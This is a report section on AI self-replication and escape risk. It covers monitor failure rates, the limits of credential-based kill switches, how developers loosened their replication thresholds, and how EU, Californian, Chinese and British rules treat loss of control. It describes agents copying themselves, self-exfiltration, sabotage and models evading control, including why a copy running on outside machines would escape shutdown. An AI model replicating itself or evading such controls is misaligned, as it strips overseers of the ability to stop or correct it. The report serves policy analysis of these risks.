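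Thirty minutes is shorter than the time Air and colleagues' agents took to make one copy, so the deadline is about right if the monitor detects the problem, which is far from certain. Axios also describes a test in which Anthropic ran its own monitor ten times on each of 40 specially designed simulated attacks. The monitor missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight every time.

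MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets a customer stop anything from a single request to all of a company's agents by blocking the credentials they use. MuleSoft says the block works even if an agent tries to evade it. But a copy of an agent running on somebody else's computer, with its own accounts, would not depend on those credentials, and OpenAI's staff could not pause it either.

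A search can take a long time even when one company has authority over every machine. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI needed about ten days to find and shut down the last version of the model family. Responders to a wider escape would have to do the same across many companies and countries, and would need permission at each step.

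## How do developers and governments treat the ability to self-replicate?

Developers can test whether a model is able to self-replicate before they release it, while they still control every copy. In their first safety policies, in 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI both treated this ability as a sign that a model might need stronger safeguards. Both companies have since reduced its role in their policies. Governments have instead given the subject more attention, and some laws and voluntary codes now mention replication or loss of control.

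### Anthropic's trigger becomes a checkpoint

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required stricter safeguards once a model reached certain levels of ability. According to a comment on the LessWrong post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, one such level was "early signs of autonomous self-replication ability", which would require ASL-3 protections. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling* puts the threshold at passing at least half of a set of tasks, where one success in ten attempts counted as a pass.

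That was a low bar. If replication took four steps and a model succeeded at each step one time in ten, it would complete all four only once in 10,000 attempts, assuming the steps were independent. An early warning should have a low bar, because safeguards take a long time to build. But IAPS pointed out that such a score is hard to translate into a level of danger to society.

Version 2.0, in October 2024, replaced the trigger with a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would test the model further and prepare stronger safeguards faster, but would not automatically have to apply them. Anthropic explained that it had originally chosen replication because it wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It no longer believed that the ability, at the levels it had first considered, called for ASL-3.

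Anthropic defined the new checkpoint as the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take two to eight hours. It mentioned replication only in brackets, as another ability that might deserve similar attention. A model good at ordinary programming might therefore reach the checkpoint without being able to set up a copy of itself.

Anthropic had started using the new kind of test before it changed the policy. In a list of cases where it had not followed the first policy exactly, it said it had replaced the "placeholder" autonomy tasks with others it considered a stronger test. It also said some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as giving a model several attempts and keeping the best. Allowing several attempts can matter a great deal when testing for replication, where one success may be enough, but Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had seriously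 underestimated its models.

Anthropic was also shifting its attention from escape to sabotage. When it excluded sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, it reasoned that the main danger from models that can automate research was sabotage inside the company, which doesn't require anyone to take the weights.

### What replaced the checkpoint

Replication stopped triggering ASL-3 in 2024, and version 3.0 removed the replication checkpoint in February 2026. Air and colleagues describe this less precisely, writing that version 3.0 dropped replication from the ASL-3 thresholds entirely. The current version, 3.4, has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research.

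Anthropic (2026) gave reasons for the rewrite that were not specific to replication. It had found preset ability thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected. Models had clearly come close to some of them, but it could not establish with the available tests whether they had passed. The company also thought that one developer might be unable to build the safeguards for later levels alone, and that governments had become less interested in safety rules. The new policy therefore asks developers to argue that the overall risk is low, instead of setting tests and safeguards in advance.

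The threshold for high-stakes settings comes closest to covering escape. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic recommends that a developer with such systems make a strong argument that the systems will not carry out such sabotage. In its risk reports, Anthropic still assesses self-exfiltration as one route to catastrophe.

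This broader measure has the advantage of covering rogue deployments inside the developer, which a replication test could easily miss. But it leaves out small models that can spread even though nobody relies on them. This omission matters little for Anthropic, which keeps its weights private. It would matter more if developers of open-weight models adopted the same list.

Anthropic no longer has a public threshold for replication. This has probably not made its model weights easier to steal, because the company adopted its ASL-3 protections over concerns about biological and chemical weapons, and those protections remain in place. But a model could now get much better at replicating without automatically requiring the company to add any safeguard.

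The replication results of 2026 did not change this. Version 3.4 took effect in July, two months after Air and colleagues published their tests, and none of its five listed changes concerns replication. Anthropic still listed it as the latest version on 2 December, after its researchers had forecast that small models might soon replicate.

Anthropic announced in November that it had met its threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing that bases this on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, rather than on what current models have done. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." The announcement could affect escape indirectly. Once a risk report covers a model past this threshold, the policy requires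 an outside review if the public version omits information a reader would need to judge the risk. That review would include the company's case against self-exfiltration.

### OpenAI's research category

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked "model autonomy" as one of its main risks. Pan and colleagues note that the framework's critical risks included "self-replication with minimal human instruction". OpenAI's updated *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) split model autonomy into three parts. Self-improvement stayed a "tracked category", while autonomous replication and long-range autonomy (carrying out long plans without human direction) became "research categories".

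If a model reaches the "high" level in a tracked category, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it, and at the "critical" level it needs them during development too. For a research category, OpenAI promises to study the threat, develop better tests and publish summaries of its findings where feasible.

To be tracked, a risk must meet five conditions:

- There is a plausible path from the ability to severe harm.
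- Tests can measure the ability.
- The harm would be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021.
- The harm would be immediate, or nobody could feasibly put it right.

OpenAI said that its threat models for replication were not yet mature enough to make replication a tracked category, but that it might qualify later. OpenAI lists making it a tracked category as the potential response, but does not say what result would lead to that change.

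OpenAI's definition of replication is also narrow. A model must be able to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm, all without using an ability that OpenAI tracks elsewhere. Hacking is tracked elsewhere, so an agent that spread by breaking into servers would fall under cybersecurity, where the "high" level includes automated attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Air and colleagues are right that the ability to replicate no longer delays a release by itself, but strong hacking ability still could. The kind of replication left in the research category is closer to a copy renting and paying for its own machines.

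In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi argues that replication should be tracked even if nobody can identify the specific harm it would cause. Zvi says that to "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail" is a doomed approach, especially for autonomous systems. This objection is strongest for the last of OpenAI's conditions, because if people could not recall a replicating system once it had spread, a detailed account of the harm could come too late to prevent it. But a company that stopped for every vaguely worrying ability would release very little.

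The measurement condition has become easier to meet since April 2025, because several teams have published complete replication tests. The dispute is mostly about severity, which depends on what the copies could do after spreading.

Zvi also objected that the framework omitted persuasion, which could help a system find people to host it. OpenAI answered that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. It still restricts political manipulation through its rules for how models behave and how people may use them.

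The monitoring and safety requirements that OpenAI has added since the Hugging Face incident do not amount to making replication a tracked category again.

### Google and Meta

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, had a threshold close to the idea of an independent system, which a model would reach if it could acquire resources and use them to run and sustain extra copies of itself on rented hardware. The February 2025 version replaced this threshold with two levels of "instrumental reasoning", meaning the awareness and stealth that a model would need to undermine human control. Much like Anthropic, Google moved from a test of copying to a broader test of whether people could still oversee the model.

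Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, started from catastrophic outcomes and covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, with no threshold for replication. OpenAI said that Meta's framework partly informed its own five conditions.

### Looser thresholds, stronger models

The companies gave self-replication a smaller role in their policies while their models were getting better at it. Air and colleagues describe this history in the paper that reports their replication tests. The most successful model in those tests was Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released the same month it rewrote its policy. A reader could easily conclude from this timing that developers changed their thresholds because their models were about to reach them.

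The timing is weak evidence of that motive. In 2024, when Anthropic dropped the trigger, the best agents were still failing at many parts of the process. Opus 4.6's results came from an easy target, so they don't show that it could have escaped from Anthropic. A company that sets a threshold before it understands a danger should be willing to correct that threshold.

But a threshold that is too low is usually corrected by raising it. Anthropic could have chosen a harder test, such as whether a model can break into well-defended machines and keep copies running while a security team tries to remove them. Instead, it chose broader measures that depend more on its own judgement. These may describe the danger better, but they make it harder for outsiders to tell when a model has become dangerous or whether the company has kept its commitments.

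### From red lines to law

GovAI writes that company policies like these also served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union. The texts that governments and scientists have produced differ greatly in force.

| Text | Is it binding? | Whom it covers | What it requires on replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement, 2024 | No | Nobody | Nothing, but it calls for a limit on the ability |
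| EU AI Act and code of practice | The Act is, the code is voluntary | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models offered in the EU | Assessment of loss of control, and reports of self-exfiltration |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Developers of frontier models, with more duties for the largest | No specific test, but reports of some incidents |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | No | Developers, service providers and users | Nothing, but it names replication as a risk |
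| UK call for human control, 2026 | No | Governments that agree to it | Nothing specific |

The Beijing statement came out of a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in March 2024. The signatories, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, proposed five red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". The others concerned power-seeking, help with weapons development, cyberattacks and deception. The scientists wanted developers to be responsible for showing that their systems would not cross these lines.

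The line on replication, read literally, forbids the ability to self-replicate, even if a system never uses it. Several models that anyone can download have probably crossed it already, since Pan and colleagues' agents copied themselves without help once told to. A ban on the act of copying without approval would be easier to reconcile with these results, but harder for regulators to check before a model's release.

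### The European code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and an explanatory passage in the Act lists models making copies of themselves among the possible risks. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against security threats, even if they publish the weights. The European Commission has had the power to fine developers since August 2026.

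The code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, but the Act still applies to it, so it has to show compliance by other means. Signatories must assess four risks for every model in this class, including loss of control, and the code lists self-replication as a possible source of that risk. They must run up-to-date evaluations of the risk but can choose the tests, so one company might measure complete replication and another only some of the skills involved.

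Under the code, a signatory that learns of a serious security breach, including a model exfiltrating its own weights, must send an initial report within five days. This is the most direct rule on escape among the texts in the table. It would help only if the developer noticed the breach, and it places no duty on a person who downloads an open-weight model and deliberately releases an agent.

### California's law

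California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. One way this could happen, under the law, is a model "evading the control" of its developer or user.

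The law doesn't require a replication test, because it lets companies design their own tests. But the largest developers must consider the risk that models used internally could get around oversight, and must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of internal use. These requirements cover rogue deployments that a check before public release would miss.

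Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But loss of control and exfiltration of weights count only if they cause death or injury. A developer might therefore not have to report, on those grounds, a model that copied itself to a rented server without injuring anyone. The incident could still be reportable if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to produce such behaviour, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The European code does not require injury, so it is better suited to catching an escape early.

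### China and Britain

China's first AI Safety Governance Framework, published by a national standards committee in September 2024, warned that future AI might acquire outside resources, replicate itself and try to take control from people. The second version, published a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Both versions are guidance, while China's binding rules for public generative AI services mainly concern content, personal data and security, and don't require replication tests. Draft rules from December 2025 on human-like chatbots dealt with emotional dependence, which could affect how many people want to keep a system running.

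Chinese researchers have gone further than the rules require. In 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, published a voluntary framework that covers loss of control. The laboratory has since tested models for self-replication.

Britain's AI Security Institute built one of the main replication benchmarks, but the institute relies on developers' cooperation, and no British law requires developers to run such tests. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law.
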